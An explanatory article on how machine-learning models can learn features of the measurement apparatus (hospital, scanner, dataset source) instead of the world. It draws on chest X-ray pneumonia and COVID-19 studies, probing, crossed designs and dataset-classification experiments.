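# Detecting when a learned feature tracks the measurement apparatus instead of the world

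## What it means for a feature to track the apparatus

Machine-learning models learn from measurements, which depend on the instrument as well as the thing measured. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018). Networks of the same kind could also identify the hospital almost without error, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another, so the hospital was a good predictor of the diagnosis.

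This can happen to any model trained on recorded data. A model of brain scans may pick up the make of the scanner, and a text classifier may pick up the habits of the people who wrote its labels. More test data from the same source will not expose the problem, because that data contains the same cue. The problem appears when the hospital buys a new scanner, or when a researcher cites the model's accuracy as evidence that a disease leaves a visible trace in the image.

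A data point can be written as *x* = *g*(*w*, *a*), where *w* is the state of the world, such as the condition of a patient's lungs, *a* is the apparatus, and *g* is the whole measurement process. The *apparatus* is everything that turns that state into a data point or a label: the scanner and its settings, the file compression, the annotator, or, for a language model, the prompt template. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) similarly treats a medical image as an imperfect measurement of an anatomy that nobody observes directly, and allows the measurement to differ from one setting to the next.

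A learned feature is a quantity *f*(*x*) that the model computes from the data point *x*. The model receives only *x*, so every feature has the form *f*(*g*(*w*, *a*)) and can vary with either *w* or *a*. A feature tracks the world to the extent that it changes with *w* when *a* is fixed, and the apparatus to the extent that it changes with *a* when *w* is fixed. The same feature can track both.

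### Embeddings, probes and scores

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The *embedding* of the input is the list produced just before the final prediction. An X-ray's embedding may hold about a thousand numbers, none with an obvious meaning by itself. The *encoder* is the part of the network that produces embeddings. Researchers often take an encoder from a *foundation model*, a large model pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks, and use it as a *frozen encoder*, meaning they don't change its weights.

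A researcher can find out what the embeddings contain by training a *linear probe*, a classifier or regression that multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Decodability* is how well the probe predicts an attribute, such as the scanner, on inputs that were not used to train it.

A common measure of a classifier's performance is the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

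Plain accuracy is hard to compare between tasks because a random guess between two scanners is right more often than a random guess among six. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) corrects for this by rescaling balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each category, averaged over the *K* categories. The corrected score is (balanced accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*), with negative values set to zero. A balanced accuracy of 0.70 becomes 0.40 with two categories and 0.64 with six.

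### Encoding, reliance and origin

Someone who reports that a model "learned the scanner" may be making any of three claims:

- *Encoding*: a probe can predict the apparatus from the model's embeddings.
- *Reliance*: the model's output changes because of the apparatus, so that the same patient would get a different prediction on another machine.
- *Equipment origin*: the difference between sites that the model picks up comes from the equipment, and not from the people measured there.

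The claim about origin matters because many datasets do not record the apparatus in detail. They record the *site* where the data was collected. Rahbar points out that this label combines the scanner, the scan settings and the people each site recruited. Evidence that a model encodes or relies on the site therefore does not by itself show that it encodes or relies on the equipment.

A model can encode which hospital an X-ray came from without relying on that information. Suppose a network turns each X-ray into two numbers. The number *u* rises with cloudiness in the lungs, and *v* is 1 for images from hospital A and 0 for images from hospital B. If the disease score is *u*, a probe can still read the hospital perfectly from *v*, but deleting *v* would change no diagnosis. If the score is instead *u* + *v*, the model relies on the hospital, because every patient at hospital A scores one point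 higher than an equally sick patient at hospital B.

We still don't know what *v* responds to. It could be hospital A's metal token. But if hospital A treats only children, hospital B treats only adults, and both use identical machines with the same settings, *v* may respond to small ribcages. In that case, *v* would stay at 1 if a child from hospital A were scanned on hospital B's machine. The model would be relying on a difference between the sites that doesn't come from the equipment.

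Researchers have found each gap in practice. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks rely on the information they encode, using networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A small probe still recovered the tense of other sentences from one such network's embeddings with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on the same number of mixed-tense pairs and 50 percent for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used to initialize the networks. When they used random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to roughly 60 percent, still above chance.

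Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, similarly argue that successfully probing a chest X-ray model for patients' race is a necessary but not sufficient condition for the model to be relying on race. They compare this to sorting objects by colour and by shape. The two tasks can use the same features but weight them differently, so a probe on the colour network can classify shape perfectly even though shape plays no part in the network's decisions about colour. Successful probing is a necessary condition only if the probe is capable enough, since a linear probe can miss information that the embedding encodes in a more complex form.

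A feature can track the site where data was collected without tracking the equipment used there. One example comes from COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays for training COVID-19 detectors. According to *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), its images of children are almost all in the class of pneumonia from other causes. A model can therefore do well on that class by recognizing a child's chest. Scanners did not produce this shortcut, so standardizing them would not remove it.

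### Why observation alone can fail

Suppose 100 sick patients go to hospital A and 100 healthy patients go to hospital B. A disease feature is 1 when the lungs show disease, and a hospital feature is 1 when the image carries hospital A's marker. The two features give identical outputs on these 200 patients' images, and each has an AUC of 1. No statistic computed only from the outputs and labels can distinguish them, even with more patients in the same pattern. The encoding test also fails, because a probe could predict the hospital perfectly from the disease feature even though that feature responds only to lungs.

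This was a serious problem in early COVID-19 imaging research. Many groups took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their comparison images from another. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) describes image source in such a combined dataset as completely confounded with the diagnosis.

Now add 20 patients who break the pattern.

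| Patients | Number | Disease feature | Hospital feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sick, hospital B | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The disease feature is right for all 220 patients. The hospital feature is right for 200 of them and wrong for all 20 new patients. Its AUC over the whole group is still 0.91, which many readers would take for a good detector. But it has the same value for every patient within a hospital, so its AUC within either hospital is exactly 0.5.

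A handful of such patients is enough to expose the hospital feature in a test, but it may not be enough to keep a model from learning it. Real signs of disease are imperfect, so suppose the disease feature is right for only 85 percent of patients at each hospital. It gets 187 of the 220 right, fewer than the hospital feature, so training that rewards accuracy will favour the hospital feature. Combining the two does not help much, because the hospital feature shifts the odds of disease by a factor of 10 and the disease feature by a factor of about 5.7. When they disagree, the better guess on these data still follows the hospital feature.

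Varying *a* with *w* held fixed, or *w* with *a* held fixed, separates the features. Measuring the same lungs at both hospitals shows whether a feature responds to the apparatus, but a feature that passes this test may be useless because it never changes at all. Measuring sick and healthy lungs at one hospital shows whether the feature responds to disease. A *crossed design* measures the same subjects or scenes with several pieces of apparatus, so it provides both kinds of variation.

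von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, give a mathematical version of the point. They divide whatever generates an image into content, which stays the same between two views of it, and style, which may change. They prove that under certain conditions such pairs of views are enough to recover the content part, up to a reversible re-coding. The guarantee covers only what the pairs actually vary: if every pair comes from the same scanner, the scanner counts as content.

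The 20 extra patients in the table make it possible to separate the effect of disease from that of the hospital, but separating the effect of the hospital's machine from that of its patients requires scanning the same people on different machines. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) divides site differences in brain scans into measurement bias, which comes from scanners and settings, and sampling bias, which comes from differences between the groups of participants. The two ordinarily vary together in multi-site data because each site scans its own participants on its own machine. The team therefore scanned the same nine healthy men at 12 sites, so any systematic difference between sites had to come from the measurement. They used the results to estimate both biases in a larger collection of patients and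 volunteers. However, all the autism patients came from a single site, so the estimated effect of autism still included anything peculiar to that site's autism patients.

Crossed data are expensive to collect. *Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) describes the straightforward solution, imaging one fixed group of patients under every possible acquisition process, but dismisses it as unrealistic. It instead alters existing images to imitate other acquisition processes. This keeps the anatomy fixed by construction, but the alterations cover only those effects of the apparatus that somebody thought to simulate.

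### Shortcut learning, and trait and method

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the wider problem its current name, *shortcut learning*, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their toy example has the same structure as the two hospitals. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would have worked equally well on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data showed which of these rules was intended.

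Shortcuts and apparatus features overlap but are not the same. A classifier that identifies cows by looking for grass uses a shortcut, but the grass was part of the scene. A network may also encode which scanner took an image when scanner and diagnosis are unrelated, in which case the scanner offers no shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts partly by their failure on different data, which is too narrow a test for apparatus features. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, an essay that accompanied the pneumonia study, discusses portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients too sick to leave their beds. Because hospitals everywhere do this, a model that detects the portable machine and raises its estimate of disease would probably keep working at a new hospital. It would still be relying on the machine, so success at a new site does not prove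 that a feature tracks the disease.

Psychologists faced this problem long before it arose in neural networks. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe every test as a combination of a trait, which the test is meant to measure, and a method, the procedure used to measure it. Both contribute to differences in people's scores. To separate them, Campbell and Fiske propose measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlating all the measures. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

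An experimenter in the 1930s measured hunger and thirst in rats with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each wheel measure agreed with its own repetition (0.83 and 0.92). Wheel and box measures of the same drive correlated much less, at 0.48 for hunger and 0.33 for thirst. The wheel itself accounted for a good part of the scores, so someone who used only the wheel could have wrongly concluded that hunger and thirst are practically one drive.

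Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Scanning a patient twice on one machine tests reliability, and a feature that tracked only that machine's quirks would easily pass.

*EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, builds such a matrix for nine symptoms and five protocols, using judgements of whether each symptom could be assessed at all. The average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom across protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms within one protocol. These fell to 0.620 and −0.069 once each participant's own average was subtracted. So the 0.309 arose largely because some participants scored higher than others on everything, and shared protocol alone explains it poorly. Differences between participants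 are as easy to confuse with effects of procedure here as they are when comparing hospitals.

Whether something counts as part of the trait or part of the method depends on the investigator's purpose. Campbell and Fiske note that a tendency to agree with every question distorts one psychologist's attitude test but is what another wants to measure. Similarly, the camera's signature is a nuisance to someone classifying photographs but is what a forensic examiner looks for. Campbell and Fiske also warn that a measure can never be completely separated from other causes, because showing that it overlaps little with some measures supports no dependable conclusion about those left out. For example, a feature that is stable across two scanners may still change on a third.

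## How chest X-ray models learned the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the journal version of the pneumonia study, knew of no earlier work that had checked whether networks for reading X-rays still performed well at hospitals outside their training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept Indiana as an outside test. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

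| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, where neither of the other networks scored higher. The Indiana figure is imprecise because there were just 39 cases of pneumonia (95 percent confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). Even so, it is the pooled score that needs explaining, rather than the lower score in Indiana, because pooling the test images raised the score far above what the network achieved at either hospital.

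### Why the hospital alone scores 0.86

Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2 percent of NIH's. A model that ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient will therefore do well on the pooled data, even if it uses no information about the lungs.

The AUC compares a random positive case with a random negative one. Let *a* be the share of positives that come from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of negatives that do. If the positive case is from Mount Sinai and the negative case from NIH, the ranking is right. This happens with probability *a*(1 − *b*). If both come from the same hospital, they tie and count as half. This happens with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). In the remaining pairs the ranking is wrong. Adding up gives

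AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = ½(1 + *a* − *b*).

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positives and 27,881 of the 138,648 negatives, so *a* is 0.915, *b* is 0.201 and the AUC is 0.857. Zech and colleagues report an AUC of 0.861 for this ranking on the test images, whose mix of cases may not exactly match that of the full collection.

The same counts explain most of the 0.931. About 73 percent of all positive–negative pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a network that recognizes the hospital can rank every one of those pairs correctly. Only a quarter of the pairs come from within one hospital, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help. A pooled AUC well above the AUC at every individual site is therefore a warning sign, and checking for it requires no new data. It means the model's scores shift from site to site,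 though it doesn't show whether equipment or patients cause the shift.

In this study, most Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Some of the difference in pneumonia prevalence between sites may therefore have come from the labelling, which is part of the measurement apparatus.

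### Changing only the prevalence

The team then tested whether the gap in prevalence led networks to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 percent of every cohort. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. In the table below, the AUC for ranking patients by hospital alone is calculated from the formula, and the last two columns show the study's results for a network trained on each cohort.

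| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in pneumonia prevalence between the training hospitals grew, the network did better on images from those hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. This is the study's best evidence that the network relied on the hospital as a cue, because the researchers varied how useful that cue was while holding the number of images and the overall prevalence fixed. The gains are clear, but the losses in Indiana are less certain because 39 cases leave wide confidence intervals. The interval is 0.552 to 0.730 for the cohort with the most pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.645 to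 0.819 for the balanced cohort.

### The metal token and the rest of the image

Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95 percent of NIH images, 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai images and 95.6 percent of Indiana images. One easy clue was the laterality token, a metal marker in the corner of the image that shows which side of the body is which. Its appearance often differed between hospitals. An obvious remedy is to crop it out or paint over it.

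The researchers applied the hospital classifier separately to each of the 49 regions in the 7 by 7 grid that the network's last convolutional layer uses to represent an image. Across 100 NIH X-rays, the classifier identified NIH with at least 95 percent certainty from an average of 35.7 regions per image, and never from fewer than 21. Each region's representation at that layer also includes information from the surrounding image, so the result does not prove that a small cut-out patch would be enough to identify the hospital.

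Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested the point more directly by removing parts of the image before training. The network had to identify which of four large public collections an image came from: NIH's, Stanford's CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR from Boston or PadChest from Spain. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With the images cropped to the lungs and both top corners blacked out, accuracy was 99.3 percent. It was 99.0 percent with only lung and heart tissue visible, and 88.6 percent with only thin white outlines of the organs left.

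The outlines contain no contrast, noise or text. A scanner could still affect them through the way patients stand or through errors in the software that traced the organs, but differences between the patients' bodies are another likely cause. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) selected images from the same collections for *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, and 63 percent of the PadChest patients in their selection were over 65, compared with 12 percent of the NIH patients. Their classifier also recognized the four collections almost perfectly. They attribute this to scanners, protocols, image processing and text markers, but their experiment cannot rule out age differences as a cause.

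*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports that networks can recognize a patient's age from the X-ray with an AUC of 0.90, and sex with an AUC of 0.96. When the training images were skewed towards older patients, a standard network for heart failure generalized poorly, with an AUC of 0.66. A network pretrained on other data reached 0.84.

### Two machines in one hospital

A model trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a Mount Sinai bedside scan came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The team found out why only after looking through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive held the Fujifilm images in inverted colours, with air in white, and those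 images also carried distinctive text.

Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1 percent against 32.8 percent, so the machine carried a little information about the diagnosis. The wards supplied 93 percent of the scans, and the formula gives an AUC of only 0.51 for ranking patients by department. A network trained on these images could encode the machine's identity perfectly and gain almost nothing by relying on it. The gain would be much larger in a hospital that sent its sickest patients to one machine and everyone else to another.

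### COVID-19 detectors

The gain was largest in the early COVID-19 datasets that took positives from one source and negatives from another. In those datasets *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the source alone has an AUC of 1. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset to see what networks learned from it. The positives were 408 images from 262 patients, taken from a public repository of images collected from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negatives were the 112,120 images from NIH.

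Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources. They lost half their predictive performance on a second dataset, which paired 1,596 COVID-19 images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital in the region. The researchers had expected the second dataset to be safer to train on because a single research team had published both parts. But networks trained on it also did well on their own test images and badly on the first dataset. Its negatives still came from a different period than its positives, and from one hospital instead of several.

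DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. The first was that large networks may be especially prone to learning shortcuts, but simpler models showed the same drop. The second was that images chosen for scientific papers may show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital images. The drop remained when the researchers relabelled the Spanish images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

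To see what the networks were using, the team made heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. These are plausible shortcuts the networks could have used, though it is unclear how far to trust such heatmaps.

The team also trained a CycleGAN, a system of networks that translates images between two groups. One network redraws a negative X-ray until a second network cannot tell it from a positive one, and a third must turn the result back into the original. Comparing the images before and after shows what separates the groups. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often gained or lost laterality markers, and their borders changed in brightness.

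The classifier might not rely on every difference between two sets of images, so the researchers tested specific differences by editing images by hand. They swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the predicted odds by about a million, and the positive image's log-odds fell by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders up into the top corners, where the positive images tended to have them, and the log-odds rose by 6.57. These results are direct evidence that the classifier relied on the markers and the shoulder position, although each figure describes a single image.

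Probably few patients were misdiagnosed this way. In an account published by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked, DeGrave judged that such models were rarely or never used clinically. At least one, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, possibly only for research.

### When the new hospital shares the shortcut

Testing at another hospital exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on one of their datasets could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body in images from the other. Both datasets also had the positioning difference between positive and negative images. A classifier could use any of these shortcuts and keep part of its score at the new hospital. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance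 came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining score came from the shared shortcuts.

A standard example of a widely shared shortcut is the chest drain, which doctors often insert to treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a network that relies on them may pass an external test but would miss untreated patients arriving at an emergency department. Although the drain is part of the scene rather than the apparatus, a cue from portable X-ray machines can go undetected in an external test for the same reason.

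A drop in performance at a new hospital does not prove that a model used a shortcut. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of the four public collections and tested them on the other three without changing the decision thresholds. Averaged over six labels, one network trained on PadChest correctly identified 72 percent of negative cases there but only 0.5 percent on Stanford's images, where it called almost everything positive. Its scores may have shifted because of the equipment, but the two collections also differ in their patients and in the software that extracted labels from the reports. The size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the network design, so a better design alone is unlikely to fix it.

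### Auditing a dataset before training

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The paper focuses on contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its image processing and which cropping cannot remove.

They took 46,894 X-rays without abnormal findings from the Boston collection, split them at random into two halves and altered the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart has to learn contrast, because neither half shows disease. They trained another network on sharpness in the same way, and call both networks *shortcut detectives*.

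Before using a detective, the researchers tested it in two ways. The first test used COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, which had collected positive and negative images at the same hospitals over the same months. The detective should not separate these classes. If it did, it might be responding to the disease itself, since COVID-19 also changes how the lungs look. For the second test, the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, so the detective should separate the classes perfectly. Across five network designs, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56 in the first test and perfect in the second.

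The researchers then ran the detectives on four other COVID-19 datasets. If the AUC for a property is far from 0.5, the positive and negative images differ in that property.

| Dataset | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (public, many sources) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (11 hospitals around Valencia) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (many American institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

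The audit's findings matched the results when the team trained diagnostic models. A model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on the other three datasets. A model trained on the Henry Ford data had an AUC of 0.78 on Henry Ford test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the other datasets. Testing each model only on images from its own dataset would have favored the COVIDx model, even though it performed worse on other datasets.

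BIMCV also supplied the Spanish positives for DeGrave and colleagues. The audit used BIMCV positives and negatives from the same hospitals and months, and found little difference between them. DeGrave and colleagues had combined BIMCV's positives with older negatives from another collection, and their networks generalized badly. Images that are harmless in one dataset can create a shortcut when a researcher combines them with different images.

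A detective can find only the property it has learned. For example, one trained on contrast would probably miss the children in COVIDx's pneumonia class. Detectives may also miss weak shortcuts, because the small deviations in the table are no larger than those on the Henry Ford data, which the researchers assumed to be clean.

### Vision-language models

Many newer systems learn from X-rays and radiology reports together. These *vision-language models* have one encoder for images and another for text, and they are trained to give an X-ray and its report similar embeddings. Hospitals write reports differently, so the text gives the model another way to learn which hospital an image came from.

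In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) pretrained an encoder on NIH and Stanford images without disease labels. A linear probe could then identify an image's source with 98.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same pretraining raised the AUC of a pneumonia classifier on a third dataset from 0.674 to 0.780, so an encoder can evidently keep nearly all the information about the source and still become more useful elsewhere. Training the encoder to remove information about the source reduced the probe's accuracy to 85.0 percent, but it also reduced the classifier's average AUC to 0.724 and made the AUC vary much more between runs.

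In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) looked for the same kind of leakage in models that also use text. They trained on Spanish images with their reports and tested on OpenI, a collection from Indiana. OpenI does not record which hospital an image came from, so they trained probes to predict the folder that held each image. The probes succeeded, but a folder may correspond to a hospital, a machine or simply the way somebody organized the files, so the researchers claim only that the models leak a *source proxy*. Of the methods they tested for removing this information, instance normalization, which rescales each image's features to a common average and spread, hid the folder best but also reduced performance on the medical task the most.

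Their models were also poor at matching Indiana X-rays to reports. The right report came first among 6,800 candidates for at most 0.06 percent of images, compared with 0.015 percent for guessing. We can't infer much from this about the effect of changing hospitals, because the models were hardly better on images from their original Spanish hospital, where the right report came first among 15,000 candidates at most 0.15 percent of the time. The test also counted only one report as correct, even when several had equivalent text.

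Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 linear probes at successive depths of the frozen image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. Some of their data came from the Spanish hospital that produced PadChest, where two makes of scanner each produced about half the images, but 78 of the 82 pneumothorax cases in the test set came from the Philips scanners. By the formula, predicting pneumothorax from the make of scanner alone would score 0.73.

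The final probe's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.875 overall, but 0.801 on the Philips images and 0.852 on the others. As with NIH and Mount Sinai, the overall figure is higher than both separate ones. For enlarged hearts, which were about equally common on the two makes, the overall figure of 0.905 lay between the separate ones. The pattern fits a model whose scores shift with the scanner, or with the patients the hospital sent to it, but four cases on one make are far too few to confirm this.

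Pedersen and colleagues also tracked how confident the probes were at each depth. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, noise spread over the whole image had affected early layers, while a small local mark had affected late ones. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped in the early layers, which suggests that the model was responding to scanner noise. But images from the second make of scanner also had an "R" in the corner, and they could not determine whether the model was responding to the noise or to the letter.

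## Recognizing the dataset, the camera and the compression

Dack and Dai used a general test called *dataset classification* when they trained a network to name the collection a chest X-ray came from. In this test, a researcher pools images from several collections, labels each image with its source, and trains a network to predict the source from the image alone. The researcher then tests the network on new images, with equal numbers from each collection. If every collection were a random sample of the same pictures, no network could reliably do better than guessing. Higher accuracy therefore means that the collections differ in something detectable in a single image.

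The test began with ordinary photographs, though it also works on other data, including brain scans. Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced it in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* as a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 training images from each of 12 object recognition collections and trained a linear classifier to identify an image's collection from a simple summary of the image, such as a small thumbnail. The best version was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

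Some of this was expected, because certain collections had more city streets and others had more single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections. Accuracy was 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Among the cars easiest to match to their collection, those in Caltech-101 tended to be shown from the side, many in ImageNet were racing cars, and those in LabelMe were often partly hidden by small objects.

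They were worried because object recognition systems did much worse on datasets other than the one they were trained on. Car classifiers had an average precision, a score for ranking images with cars above images without them, of 53.4 percent on the dataset used for training and 27.5 percent on the others. The likely causes they list include *selection bias*, a preference for certain kinds of picture, and *capture bias*, which comes from photographers' habits. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) counts both the camera and the photographer's preferred viewpoint and lighting as capture bias, so a dataset classifier that relies on capture bias could be using traces of the apparatus or the photographer's choices about what to show.

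### Larger collections, same result

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger collections, partly to avoid these biases. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He ran the test on six of them. YFCC's images come from Flickr, WIT's from Wikipedia, and ImageNet's from search engines. CC contains captioned images from around the internet. DataComp and LAION both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

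Liu and He trained a network to identify which of three collections an image came from, using a million images from each, and tested it on 10,000 new images from each. They repeated this for all 20 combinations of three from six collections. Guessing would give 33 percent accuracy, but the networks scored above 80 percent in 16 combinations and reached 92.7 percent in one. The other four combinations, which scored between 62.8 and 72.1 percent, were the only ones that included both DataComp and LAION. Those two share a source, and their makers filtered them in similar ways.

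Most later work uses the combination of YFCC, CC and DataComp, on which the network scored 84.7 percent. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4 percent on the same task, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 adjustable weights scored 72.4 percent.

A control experiment ruled out that the networks had only memorized their training images. Liu and He divided images from YFCC at random into three artificial datasets. With few enough training images, a network could memorize which set each one belonged to, but on new images it was right only a third of the time. Networks could, however, distinguish ImageNet from ImageNetV2, even though ImageNetV2's creators tried to follow the procedure behind ImageNet's test images exactly. A network trained on 8,000 images from each was right 81.8 percent of the time,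 compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### What is left when most of the image is gone

A network could recognize which collection an image came from by its subject or by technical traces such as those of JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. Liu and He tried to disrupt such traces by damaging all training and test images in the same way. Accuracy stayed between 75 and 81 percent with distorted colours, added noise or blur. It was 78.4 percent with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4 percent at 32 by 32. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

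In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) reduced the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each version. Their reference classifier, trained on whole images, reached 82.0 percent accuracy, slightly below Liu and He's figure because it was trained for less time.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
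|---|---|
| The whole image | 82.0% |
| Only fine detail, in grey | 79.2% |
| The image after compression and reconstruction by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| A depth map, showing how far away each point is | 73.1% |
| A map that colours each pixel by type of object | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
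| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

The captions are the clearest evidence that the collections differ in content, because they contain no pixels. Blur or an unusual style could still have affected the wording, since the captioning model worked from the original images. But a simple classifier given only a list of the objects in each image was also right about 52 percent of the time.

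Zeng and colleagues attribute the differences in content to how each collection was assembled. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, probably because Flickr users upload personal photographs and landscapes. DataComp has many products on white backgrounds. Its makers kept images that resembled ImageNet's, which tend to show a single object, and images that closely matched their captions, a criterion that favours pictures containing text.

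The kinds of information in the table overlap, so the gap between the 82.0 percent for whole images and the 63.8 percent for captions does not measure the effect of processing. When Zeng and colleagues gave a classifier both outlines and labelled boxes, it scored 73.1 percent, the same as with outlines alone.

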